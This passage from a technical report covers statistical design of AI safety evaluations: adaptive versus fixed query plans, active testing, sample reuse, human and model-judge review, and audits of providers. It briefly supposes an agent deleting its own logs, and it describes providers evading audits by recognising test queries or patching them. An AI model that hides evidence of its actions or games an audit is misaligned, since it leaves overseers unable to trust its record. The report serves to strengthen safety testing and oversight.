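The tester can also use feedback to decide where to send the remaining queries. Suppose the tester has 1,000 queries, and real use is split equally between two kinds of request. The target model fails on 50% of the first kind and 1% of the second, so the overall failure rate is 25.5%.

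If the tester draws from all requests at random, the standard error is 1.38 points. If the tester sends exactly 500 queries of each kind, it falls to 1.14 points, because chance no longer affects the mix. Neither plan needs any feedback. The standard error is smallest when the tester divides the queries in proportion to each group's share of use times its standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.0995, so the best split is 834 and 166, which lowers the standard error to 0.95 points. About 691 queries divided in this proportion would be as precise as 1,000 divided evenly, a reduction of 31%.

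The tester doesn't know the two rates at the start but can get a good guess from a small pilot batch of, say, 50 queries of each kind. In about 60% of such pilots, the second kind produces no failures, which would suggest a standard deviation of zero and no further queries of that kind. To avoid this, the tester can add one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe answer to each group before calculating the split. If the pilot finds 25 failures of the first kind and none of the second, the total allocation becomes 785 and 215, and the standard error is still 0.95 points. Averaged over the possible pilot results for the second kind, this two-round plan achieves about nine-tenths of the reduction in variance that the best split would give.

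Combining the two rounds introduces a slight bias. When the pilot finds no failures in the second group, the tester sends fewer queries from that group in the next round, so there is less new data to correct the lucky result. In this example, the second group's estimated rate averages 0.96% instead of 1%. The bias is tiny compared with the standard error, but it makes the model look safer than it is. The tester can remove the bias by estimating the rate separately in each round and combining the estimates with weights fixed in advance.

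The saving is smaller when the groups are more alike. If their failure rates are 5% and 2%, the best split saves less than 5% of the queries, and pausing to find it may not be worth the wait. The best split for estimating the overall rate can also be bad for safety. Even if all 166 queries of the second kind produced no failures, the upper bound on that group's failure rate would be about 1.8%. If the rare failures are the dangerous ones, the tester may reasonably send most of the queries to that group.

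### Unequal sampling with weights

Active testing applies the same idea to individual queries. The tester gives promising queries a higher chance of selection, then weights each result to correct for this. If the pool has N queries and each draw selects query i with probability qᵢ, that query's result gets weight 1/(Nqᵢ).

Suppose 100 queries in a pool of 1,000 look suspicious and fail 30% of the time. The other 900 fail 1% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 3.9%. If a tester draws half the sample from the suspicious group, the raw failure rate will average 15.5%, about four times the true rate. The tester can correct this by multiplying each result from the suspicious group by 0.2 and each result from the other group by 1.8, which brings the average back to 3.9%. This estimate needs about 45% fewer queries than simple random sampling for the same precision.

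The tester can also sample the suspicious group too heavily. If 95% of the draws come from that group, each failure among the ordinary queries has a weight of 18, so a few of them can change the estimate a lot. The tester would then need more than four times as many queries as with simple random sampling for the same precision.

Weighting can correct the failure rate from an adaptive test only if the tester knows each query's chance of selection and every query in the distribution had some chance of being selected. New prompts aimed at a weakness found in the first round usually have no known chance of selection, so weighting can't correct their failure rate.

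*CELEUS* (2026) combines active testing with a confidence sequence. The target model first answers every query in a fixed pool, and the method then selects which answers to label, for example by human judgement, so it saves labels but not target-model runs. Before labelling begins, a smaller model helps predict each answer's score. The estimate starts from these predictions, and each new label corrects it by the difference between the real and predicted scores, divided by the probability of selecting that answer. Answers whose predictions seem least reliable are more likely to be selected, but every answer keeps at least 40% of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, which prevents any correction from getting an extreme weight.

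The tests used three public benchmarks and aimed for a 95% interval with a total width of 0.05. A standard confidence sequence with uniform sampling needed 6,889, 8,144 and 15,336 labels, while CELEUS needed 3,156, 3,242 and 5,840, or 54% to 62% fewer. A version of CELEUS with uniform sampling and no predictions needed 37% to 46% fewer labels than the standard method. So more than half of the reduction came from a better way of calculating the interval, and the rest came from active selection and the predictions together.

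Being able to stop at any time still requires extra labels. If a tester fixes the size of a random sample in advance and analyzes the results only once, the usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval of the same width with at most 1,537 labels, whatever the failure rate. That is fewer than any of these methods needed.

Both the weights and the interval have to be calculated correctly. Without the weights, CELEUS's estimates were off by about one percentage point on two benchmarks and two points on the third. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, used the same data to divide the pool into groups and to calculate the interval. In a simulated test, its interval missed the true rate 16.1% of the time instead of the stated 5%, while CELEUS's missed it 2.1% of the time.

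Hsu and Shekhar use records of how earlier models answered the same questions to predict where a new one will succeed. One of the sampling rules they derive chooses questions in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted chance of a correct answer, which applies the last section's optimal split to single questions. In their experiments with 500 questions, no sampling rule was best in every case, and uniform sampling was often competitive. Adaptive rules did less well when the new model differed from the earlier ones or when some questions had a very small chance of selection. For a tester without reliable predictions, a large random batch may therefore be close to the best available choice.

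### Matching questions to the model

Educational testers have used feedback to choose questions for decades. In computerized adaptive testing, a program estimates a test-taker's ability after each answer and picks the next question to match. The simplest version assumes that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

In a safety test, θ would be the target model's resistance to pressure, b the pressure a query applies, and a correct answer a safe one. The answer carries information p(1 − p) about θ, which is greatest, at 0.25, when the model is equally likely to fail or withstand the query. A query that the model almost always withstands provides very little information about its limit.

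Multistage testing is the batched form of adaptive testing. The test-taker answers a block of questions, and the score determines whether the next block is easier or harder. The digital SAT, an American university admissions test, uses two blocks in each section.

Suppose a tester has 40 queries available at difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, and the model's resistance is 2. Spreading all 40 evenly in one batch provides as much information as about 20 queries perfectly matched to the model's resistance. Spreading ten evenly and then sending the other 30 at difficulty 2 is equivalent to about 35 matched queries. One decision between rounds therefore closes three-quarters of the gap to a perfectly matched test, and even a tester who works item by item can't match the first few queries perfectly. But ten answers are a weak basis for that decision, and if they lead the tester to send the other 30 at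 difficulty 0, the total is equivalent to only about 18 matched queries, slightly fewer than in the one-batch test.

Published savings for language models are much larger. Pilditch cites *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), which cuts the number of questions by up to 90%, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) by Hofmann and colleagues. Their method estimates each question's difficulty from the results of earlier models, then chooses questions one at a time to suit the new model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, they report more valid and less variable scores with fifty times fewer questions. These savings compare a few well-chosen questions with many ordinary ones, so they include the benefit of knowing every question's difficulty in advance as well as the benefit of feedback.

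A new safety test usually has no earlier results for estimating how difficult each query is. The method also assumes that a model that withstands hard queries will almost certainly withstand easy ones, so it skips most of the easy ones. This assumption would be wrong for a model that resists elaborate manipulation but fails on a plain request in an unusual language, and an adaptive test might never send that request.

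## What a test plan fixed in advance protects

A list of queries written in advance would include that plain request no matter how the model did on the harder ones. Fixed plans have several similar advantages, but most matter for only one part of a test, so a tester can often keep them and still search adaptively with the remaining queries.

### Failures found and failure rates

In the 20-category example, the two-round search found an average of 23.8 failures in 200 queries, or 11.9%, but the model's failure rate across the categories was only 2.45%. If a second model failed 2.45% of the time in every category, the same search would find an average of only 4.9 failures. Reading the two results as failure rates, which Zhang and colleagues warn against for CART, would make the first model seem almost five times as unsafe, even though both models have the same overall failure rate.

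In the second model, with five queries per category in the first round, there is a 92% chance that at least one category shows a failure. The worst-looking category has an average failure rate of about 21% in that round, although its true rate is 2.45%. The tester picked the category because of these results, so the tester can't use the same results to estimate how weak it is. New queries in the second round would fail 2.45% of the time on average and expose the false alarm.

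One remedy is a separate random sample. The tester could send 400 randomly drawn queries in the first round and use the results both to estimate the failure rate and to decide where to search next, as long as the estimate leaves out failures found later. The standard error would be about 0.8 percentage points for either model. These 400 queries would find only about ten failures, while 400 queries at the search's second-round rate for the first model would find more than 80. If the developer then changes the model, the tester needs a new sample. The other remedy is to select queries with known probabilities and weight the results, as in active testing. Neither remedy requires the tester to fix the whole test in advance.

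### Many questions about one sample

The false alarm in the 20 categories came from using the same results twice. The error can become much larger when a tester asks many questions about one set of stored results. A question here means any average over the population, such as the share of all requests that are in Spanish and lead to a failure. (The literature calls these "statistical queries", but nothing is sent to the model.)

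For a question chosen before looking at the data, a standard inequality limits the chance that the average in n random samples is off by more than τ:

P(error > τ) ≤ 2e^(−2nτ²)

For k such questions, the chance that any of the answers is off by more than τ is at most k times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

τ = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

The error is therefore of order √(log k / n), the bound given in *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017). If the tester writes down all the questions first, each extra question adds very little to the margin of error. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one question, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million.

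This calculation fails when earlier answers influence later questions. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example where this happens after one look at the answers. An analyst has n records, each with d measurements that are pure noise with a true average of zero. The analyst first asks whether each measurement's sample average is above or below zero. They then create a score by adding up all the measurements, reversing the sign of those whose average was below zero, and dividing the total by √d. The true average of this score is zero, but its average in the same sample is typically around √(2/π) × √(d/n). With 400 measurements and 1,000 records, this is about 0.5, whereas a score fixed in advance would typically be off by about 0.03. The error is so much larger because the sample averages are each off by about 0.025,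 and the score adds all 400 of these errors in the same direction.

A safety tester could make this mistake by searching stored prompts for features that seem to go with failure, combining them into a risk score, and checking the score on the same prompts.

Liu and colleagues give the general result that, if the analyst answers each of k questions with the plain average of n samples, the worst-case error rises from order √(log k / n) to order √(k/n) as soon as there is a second round. Ignoring constants, the error for 1,000 questions about 10,000 samples rises from about 0.03 to about 0.32. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) also reports that plain averages do much worse when the questions are adaptive.

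The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for each round. The questions in a round then don't depend on that round's sample, so the original calculation applies to each round. Testing over r rounds takes on the order of r log k / τ² samples in total, so a total of n samples gives an error of order √(r log k / n). To answer 1,000 questions to within two percentage points, a tester needs about 13,200 samples in one round, or about 66,000 for five rounds of 200 questions.

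Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs the same order of samples without knowing where one round ends and the next begins. It answers questions from one sample and checks each answer against a reserved sample, adding noise to the comparison. When the two disagree by too much, it discards the first sample and moves to a new one, so it uses up a sample only when adaptivity has caused an error. But the constants in their formula are so large that the 1,000 questions above, with four pauses, would require about 143 million samples. A tester who knows when each round ends is much better off drawing a fresh sample.

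When fresh samples aren't available, the tester can have a program add random noise to every answer before anyone sees it. The noise hides the sample's accidental features, so the tester can't base later questions on them. According to Liu and colleagues, carefully chosen noise reduces the worst-case error to order k^(1/4)/√n, or about 0.06 in the example with 1,000 questions and 10,000 samples.

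All of these results concern reusing one sample. A tester who can still query the model can draw new queries in every round, and the results are as trustworthy as those from any other random sample. These findings therefore give little reason to prefer a fixed plan over an ordinary sequential test of a live model. They do apply to incident logs, to transcripts that took experts weeks to label, and to any model the tester can no longer query.

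It also applies to benchmarks that developers reuse. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle's data analysis competitions, where competitors submit a model, see its score on a fixed hidden test set, and submit again. At the end, the organizers score the best entries on a second, unused test set, and the comparison often shows that competitors had fitted their models to the first. A developer who adjusts a model after every run of the same 500 safety prompts faces the same risk and needs to hold back a separate set of prompts for the end.

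### Repeating an adaptive audit

Even with fresh queries, adaptivity can still make audits hard to compare. Two auditors might follow the same written procedure on the same model, each with their own random queries, and reach different conclusions in the first round without either making a mistake. They would then ask different questions in the second round.

In *Replicable Composition*, Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) study how much data it takes to prevent this. They call a procedure ρ-replicable if two runs with independent samples but the same internal random choices give the same output with probability at least 1 − ρ. If solving one problem replicably takes n samples, about nk samples are enough for k problems fixed in advance, ignoring logarithmic factors. If someone can choose each problem after seeing the earlier answers, at least on the order of nk² samples are necessary,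 even when every round uses fresh samples.

Extra samples are needed because disagreements between audits accumulate over rounds. If two audits have a 5% chance of diverging in each round, independently, they have a 40% chance of diverging somewhere in ten rounds. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the chance per round, ρ, has to fall to about 0.5%. The number of samples grows with 1/ρ², so this tenfold reduction takes about 100 times as many samples. When the problems are known in advance, a procedure can use shared random choices to make disagreements on different problems tend to occur together, and about ten times as many samples are enough.

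The proof of the lower bound uses deliberately close calls, such as deciding whether a rate is above or below 50% when it may be almost exactly 50%. If a model fails on 30% of queries and the limit is 1%, two auditors will agree without any special effort. The result matters most for audits where small differences determine what to test next.

An auditor can also publish every query and answer, so that others can resend the queries and check the verdicts. This makes the failures reproducible, but it can't show whether a second search would have found the same failures.

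### Comparing models

An adaptive search will usually send different queries to each of two models, so finding more failures in one may mean only that its search was luckier. A tester can run the same search procedure several times on each model with the same budget, but this only compares how many failures that procedure finds. Computerized adaptive testing can put models on a common scale even when they receive different questions, but only if the difficulty of each question is already known.

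A common item set is a list of queries that every model receives. It makes the comparison between models fair and more precise. Suppose an old version of a model fails on 6% of prompts and a new version fails on 4%. With separate random samples of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. If both versions receive the same 500 prompts, and 3% of prompts make both of them fail, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, because prompts on which the two versions behave the same way no longer add noise. Separate samples would need to be about 2.4 times as large to give the same precision.

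Only the queries common to all models have to be fixed in advance. The tester can send these to every model first, then search each model separately and report the two kinds of result side by side.

A common set built from one model's failures could make that model look more than five times as vulnerable as equally weak models, because the attacks that Jain and colleagues saved rarely worked on other models. To avoid this, the tester should write the set before searching any model for failures, or at least include the same number of queries from each model's search.

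Developers also keep regression sets, which are lists of queries that made an earlier version fail. They run the list on each new version to check that old failures haven't returned. Adaptive searches are a good source of entries, but the scores are easy to misread. A third of those saved attacks didn't work the second time, even though the target model was the same. A developer who made a change that had no effect and reran such a list would see the model's failure rate drop from 100% to about 67%. To measure the effect of a change, the developer has to rerun the list on the old version as well.

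### Changes between rounds

The discussion so far applies to a model that stays the same throughout the test, but a long test gives the provider time to change it, either on purpose or through routine updates. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

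They also describe a deliberate case, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators then found fewer scam advertisements, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisements systematically.

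In the 20-category test, suppose the provider sees the first-round queries and repairs the weak category before the second round. The second round then finds about one failure instead of 21, and the total is about 3.5, fewer than the 4.9 from a single batch. If the repair is genuine, users benefit, but the report understates how unsafe the model was when the test began. If the provider has only blocked prompts like the tester's, the report is misleading about the current model as well.

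Adaptive testing also makes such changes harder to notice, because failures may become rarer just because the search has moved to a different topic. With a fixed list sent in random order over several days, a steady fall in failures would be a warning sign. A sequential tester can get some of this protection by repeating a set of queries in every round. The set has to be fairly large, since a drop from 20 failures to 10 on 200 repeated queries is only about two standard errors. A provider that keeps logs could also recognize the repeats. A better safeguard is for the provider to commit to one version of the model for the whole test, if the tester can check this.

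A single batch doesn't stop a provider from cheating either. If the provider recognizes the batch as an audit, it can see all the queries and change a few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate how few it needs to change in a fairness audit based on demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, such as a loan. The minimum number of changed answers is

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

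With 400 queries split evenly between the groups, a provider whose gap is one percentage point over the limit can pass by changing two answers.

Their remedy is to hide the audit among many other queries. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate queries, say 2,000. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the answers, and sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. The auditor then reads 400 of the answers through private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which ones were read. With about a gigabyte of stored answers, each retrieval takes roughly a tenth of a second.

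A provider that wants to cheat now has to change answers throughout the candidate set. In the same example, the formula used by Godinot and colleagues shows that the provider needs about 220 changes out of 2,000 for a 95% chance of passing, though this is a cautious estimate and fewer might be enough. Suppose the auditor also includes five control queries with known answers, and the provider has an 80% chance of not recognizing each one. The chance of catching the provider is then 2% if it changes two of 400 answers and 37% if it changes 220 of 2,000. The gain was smaller in experiments on real datasets, where the chance of detection often roughly doubled. It stayed very low when one group made up only 8% of the data.

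Godinot and colleagues draw the 400 queries at random, but their protocol could also protect a limited kind of sequential test. The auditor could use early answers to choose which entries to read next, and the provider couldn't react because it has already committed to its answers and can't see which ones the auditor reads. But the auditor couldn't add new queries, because every candidate has to be on the list before the provider runs the model.

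### One exchange or many

*P2NIA* (Privacy-Preserving Non-Iterative Auditing; Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the auditor's queries altogether. The auditor tells the platform how many records it wants and which protected group it is interested in. The platform runs its model on some of its own data, then either adds noise to the records or trains a generator to produce artificial ones with similar statistics. It sends the resulting records to the auditor, who calculates the fairness measure.

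They argue mainly that outside auditors often test the wrong population. They trained a model to predict incomes in California, where its demographic parity gap was 0.01. When they measured the gap with data from other US states, the result was off by about 0.13 on average. P2NIA gives the auditor data that resembles that of the platform's own users. In tests on two census datasets, its estimates were generally more accurate than those of a conventional audit.

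However, the conventional auditor in these tests was very poorly informed and chose every attribute of a person uniformly at random from its possible values. The main accuracy results also used a weak privacy setting, under which including one person's record could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 22,000. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The gain over the conventional audit comes from the platform's data, not from having only one exchange. The auditor has to trust the platform completely, since a dishonest platform could send records from a fairer model.

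*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about single exchanges, but it studies dishonest auditors. In its setting, many auditors each hold some private queries, such as hospital records, and share only counts of how the model treated each group. Some secretly work for the provider and invent their counts. The paper assumes that the model itself answers honestly.

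If each auditor reports once, the others can't tell invented counts from an honest auditor's unusual data. In one test with 20 honest auditors, the true gap was −0.23, and anything within 0.05 of zero counted as fair. Two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model appear fair.

Biswas and colleagues therefore have the auditors report in rounds of 300 queries each. Every honest auditor compares each new report with the same sender's earlier ones, checking the mix of groups and the rate of positive decisions in each group. If the largest deviation is S standard deviations (capped at 8), the report gets a weight of 1/(1 + S)². The attackers in their experiments keep adjusting their numbers to cancel out the honest reports, and these changes expose them. For example, if an attacker reports positive decisions for half of one group in the first round and for all 150 members of that group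 in the second, the deviation is about 12 standard deviations. This is capped at 8, so the second report gets a weight of 1/81.

They tested the method on a language model that guessed people's occupations from short biographies, with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones. Without the check, an unfair model passed as fair in 97% of audits. With it, this happened in 3% of audits overall, and in 9% for the model closest to the limit. The audits without the check also ran in rounds, so rounds weren't enough without comparing reports.

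In these rounds, each auditor draws queries at random from a fixed set, and no result affects which query comes next. In this report's terms, this is a one-batch test whose results arrive in instalments. A tester could therefore fix every query in advance and still ask for results in instalments to make false reports easier to spot.

The check has a weakness, which Biswas and colleagues partly acknowledge. An attacker that repeats the same false rates in every round looks consistent, and may even get more weight than an honest auditor, whose results vary by chance. An honest auditor keeps only a quarter of the weight for a report one standard deviation off. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an attacker can no longer adjust to the honest reports. But an attacker working with the provider may already know roughly how unfair the model is, and could choose suitable false rates before the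 first round.

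## Human review of outputs in batches

Collecting results in instalments is useful only if somebody can judge them as they arrive, and people usually take far longer to judge an answer than a model takes to produce it. Suppose a tester runs 500 agent tasks overnight and two reviewers split the records, taking half an hour to read each one. They need 125 hours each, or about 16 working days. The tester has sent every query before the reviewers reach their first verdict, so the effective batch size is 500.

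This test takes about 16 days even if every query runs in one night, because its length depends on how fast the reviewers can read. The tester could instead launch four tasks an hour, which matches the reviewers' speed. If each task takes ten minutes, only about three queries start between a task's launch and its verdict, so the tester can use almost all the earlier verdicts when choosing nearly every query. However, the tester needs access to the model for the whole period and may have to give up the discount for batches.

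Suppose a reviewer discovers on the third day that the agent deleted its own logs. If the reviewer had found this in the first hour, the tester could have written more tasks involving logs. The reviewers could have added a rule about logs to the rubric and read other records with deletion commands first. They might have stopped the test if one such failure was enough to decide it. The review can still be sequential when all the tasks have already run in one batch. The tester can no longer change the queries, but the reviewers can change the rubric, the reading order and the stopping point in response to what they find.

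### Rubrics that change during review

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners grade outputs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automatic checks. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, a change that Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

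Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. Grading a few outputs before choosing criteria helped but didn't prevent later changes, and several people revised earlier grades. One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

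The study by Shankar and colleagues was small and used an ordinary task, and it doesn't show how many verdicts would change under a safety rubric. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw. *RubricCraft* (2026) builds on the finding but doesn't repeat the experiment, and nobody seems to have tested the finding on safety reviewers.

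If the reviewers of the 500 agent records change the rubric after reading 300, they may have to reread all 300, which takes another 75 hours. If they find the same problem in a calibration batch of 50, rereading takes 12.5 hours. They can often reread fewer records, because only failures can change when a criterion is loosened, and only passes when it is tightened. At a 5% failure rate, that means rechecking about 15 of the 300 records for a looser criterion and about 285 for a stricter one. If reviewers record a separate verdict for each criterion, they have to recheck only the criterion that changed.

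A calibration batch can't reveal every problem with the rubric. If 5% of outputs raise a question the rubric doesn't answer, a random batch of 20 has a 64% chance of including one, and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. If only 1% raise it, the chances are 18% and 39%. Reviewers can improve these odds by including outputs that a model judge finds suspicious, though they can't then use the batch to estimate a failure rate. If a new problem appears later, they should add a rule for it and apply that rule to the earlier outputs too, so that a change in the rubric between rounds isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

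Letting models revise the rubric would be cheaper, but the evidence isn't encouraging. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) finds that clarifying rubrics without human labels makes model judges agree more with one another but no more with people. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) warns that when a model revises a rubric for grading its own model family, the rubric can incorporate that family's standard.

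### Which output to read next

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a case. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared ways of ordering the reading. In continuous active learning, reviewers start with documents from a keyword search. A program learns from their verdicts, ranks the unread documents, and gives the reviewers the ones most likely to be relevant. It repeats this with each new set of verdicts. In one-time training, reviewers first judge a random set of documents. The program then ranks the rest once, and the reviewers read down the list.

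They simulated both methods on eight review tasks, each with between 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, using verdicts from earlier reviews. The table shows how many thousand documents the reviewers had to read, including the training set, to find three-quarters of the relevant documents (75% recall).

| Task | Share relevant | Continuous | One-time, 8,000 training documents | One-time, best training size |
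|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 164 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 26 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 154 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 36 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 204 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 37 | 37 |

On average, continuous learning needed about 9,400 documents, while one-time training needed about 46,000 even with the best training size, which nobody could know in advance. Some of this gap comes from the keyword search. When one-time training also used documents from that search, its average fell to about 30,000, still more than three times the average for continuous learning. Starting continuous learning from random documents made little difference in seven tasks. But in task 203, only two of the 1,000 random documents were relevant, and the method had to go through 637,000 documents.

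Continuous learning in these tests still worked in batches of 1,000, and batches of 100 gave only slightly better results. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, later started with a batch of one and increased the size by about 10% each time. The first 1,000 documents take 32 rounds under this rule, and the next 9,000 take only 22 more. The new version needed less reading than the old one on all four of their development tasks (about 2,300 documents instead of 3,400 on one of them), but they had also changed several other things.

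In a University of Waterloo thesis, Ghelani varied only the batch size, using 64 topics from four collections. He compared recall after the simulated reviewer had read as many documents as there were relevant ones. Recall was 75.4% when the program updated its ranking after every verdict, 72.3% with the growing batches, and 65.2% with batches of 100. Reaching 75% recall took about 24% more reading with batches of 100 than with updates after every verdict.

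Some of his topics had fewer than 100 relevant documents, so the comparison ended before a batch of 100 had produced any feedback. Ghelani, Cormack and Smucker found a smaller gap, 75% against 70.4%, in *Refresh Strategies in Continuous Active Learning*, which used a collection where every topic had at least 227 relevant documents. Much of the loss was also avoidable. In the thesis, a program reached 73.7% when it rescored everything only once per 100 verdicts but reordered a shortlist of 1,000 after every verdict.

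A program can also use the reviewer's reading time to prepare for both possible verdicts. Ghelani reports that reviewers took 13 seconds per document on average, while an update took 1.7 seconds, so the program could compute one ranking for "relevant" and another for "not relevant" while the reviewer was reading. A safety tester could likewise prepare one follow-up query for a failure and another for a safe verdict. This works for one pending verdict, but the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional one, reaching 1,024 for ten.

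This kind of ordering would help safety reviewers only if failures resemble one another enough for a program to recognize them. Ordering also matters less with 500 records than with 500,000. If reviewers are going to read all 500 anyway, a better order helps them find failures sooner but doesn't reduce the total work.

### When reviewers can stop

With continuous learning, reviewers still need a way to judge when they have found enough. Cormack and Grossman suggest that most relevant documents have probably been found once a long run of successes is followed by a low success rate, but say there is still no reliable estimate of how many remain. Batches also limit when reviewers can stop. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) considers stopping only at the end of a batch, so growing batches leave fewer chances to stop later in the review. With the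 rule above, the batch that takes the total past 10,000 contains 963 documents.

Factory inspectors use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a shipment after checking only some of it. The method is also used in document review, and *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites work on multi-stage acceptance tests of recall. Safety reviewers could use it to decide whether to accept a batch of outputs after reading only some of them. Suppose a model judge has passed 10,000 agent records as safe. The reviewers are willing to accept the batch if 1% of the records are failures the judge missed, but not if 10% are, and they allow a 5% chance of making the wrong decision in either case.

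The choice is again between one batch, two rounds and Wald's test, which inspectors call single, double and sequential sampling.

| Plan | Rule | Average read if 1% are failures | Average read if 10% are failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Read 61 and accept if there are at most two failures | 61 | 61 |
| Double | Read 35, accept if there are none and reject if there are three or more; otherwise read 31 more and accept if there are at most two in total | 44 | 44 |
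| Sequential | Apply Wald's test after each record | 40 | 24 |

At half an hour per record, the single plan takes about 30 hours of reading and the double plan about 22. The sequential plan saves only another two hours on a good pile, but about ten on a bad one. If several reviewers read at once, they lose some of that saving, as a tester does when queries are already running.

An accepted batch can still contain failures. If 1% of 10,000 records are failures, accepting the batch means missing 100 of them. If even one would change the release decision, the reviewers need to look for it directly.

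### Reviewers' mistakes

All of these plans assume that reviewers will recognize a failure when they read it, but people are worse at this when failures are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, not AI testing. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching for a target object in cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when 1% did. A 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists screening for breast cancer. They missed about 30% of cancers mixed into their normal work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% when half the cases were cancers.

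We don't know whether the effect is as large for people reading model outputs. If it were, and reviewers found no failures in 300 random outputs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1.4% instead of 1%. A second reader would help, but two people may well miss the same subtle failures.

Another remedy is to plant known failures, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto scans of real bags. If 1,000 outputs contain ten real failures, adding 100 planted ones raises the share of failures from 1% to 10% and the amount of reading by 10%. Planting failures also shows how many the reviewers miss, provided the planted ones are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

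Neighbouring items can influence a verdict too. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue reported in 2016 that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had granted asylum to the previous one. A reviewer who has just seen an extreme failure might likewise pass a milder one. Reviewers can also repeat earlier verdicts to stay consistent. One practitioner in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade for this reason, even though the output didn't seem bad. Reading outputs in random order doesn't remove these effects, but it keeps them from always favouring the same kind of output.

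Cormack and Grossman suspect that continuous learning makes reviewers more accurate, because reviewers see more relevant documents early and tend to read similar ones together. The two had no evidence for this, since their simulated reviewer always gave a document the same verdict. Relevant documents become rare again late in the review, when most of them have been found.

### Provisional verdicts from a model judge

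A tester who can't wait for human reviewers can use a model judge's provisional verdicts to choose the next queries, then replace those verdicts with the human ones when they arrive. This is usually better than choosing a whole batch without seeing any results, but the judge's mistakes affect which queries the tester chooses.

In the 20-category test, the tester used 100 first-round verdicts to decide where to send the other 100 queries, and found 23.8 failures on average. Suppose the model judge is accurate except in one harmless category, perhaps fiction, where it marks 40% of answers as failures. About 59% of the second-round queries then go to that category and 34% to the weak category, and the tester finds about 13.5 real failures on average. If human verdicts on the first round arrive halfway through the second and the tester redirects the last 50 queries, the average rises to about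 19.

Failures that the judge passes as safe are harder to correct. They don't lead to further queries, and if people read only what the judge flags, nobody finds out about them. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the passed outputs, and an acceptance plan is useful for this. Adding more model judges doesn't replace this review. Six models almost always agreed with CART's judge, but *Agreement Without Alignment* found that agreement among models can rise without their judgments getting any closer to people's.

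A model judge may also fail to follow a change in the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations but kept the answers the same. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. Another model wrote the reversed criteria and may have reversed some poorly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. After changing a rubric, the tester should check the judge against a few new human verdicts before relying on it again.

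When human verdicts are expensive, the tester also has to decide which outputs deserve one. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study this choice for mathematics and programming, where a model generates many solutions, a cheap program scores them, and an expensive check confirms whether one is correct. In a safety test, the cheap score would come from the model judge, and the expensive check would be a human reviewer confirming a failure. The total cost is

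J = c_score × N_score + c_verify × N_verify

where N_score is the number of outputs generated and scored, N_verify is the number checked, and each c is the cost per output. Let h(r) be the chance that an output with score r is a real failure. If the tester knows h and how often each score occurs, the cheapest way to find one confirmed failure is to check an output whenever h(r) exceeds a threshold τ, which solves

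c_verify × E[max(h(R) − τ, 0)] = τ × c_score

The expected total cost is then c_verify/τ.

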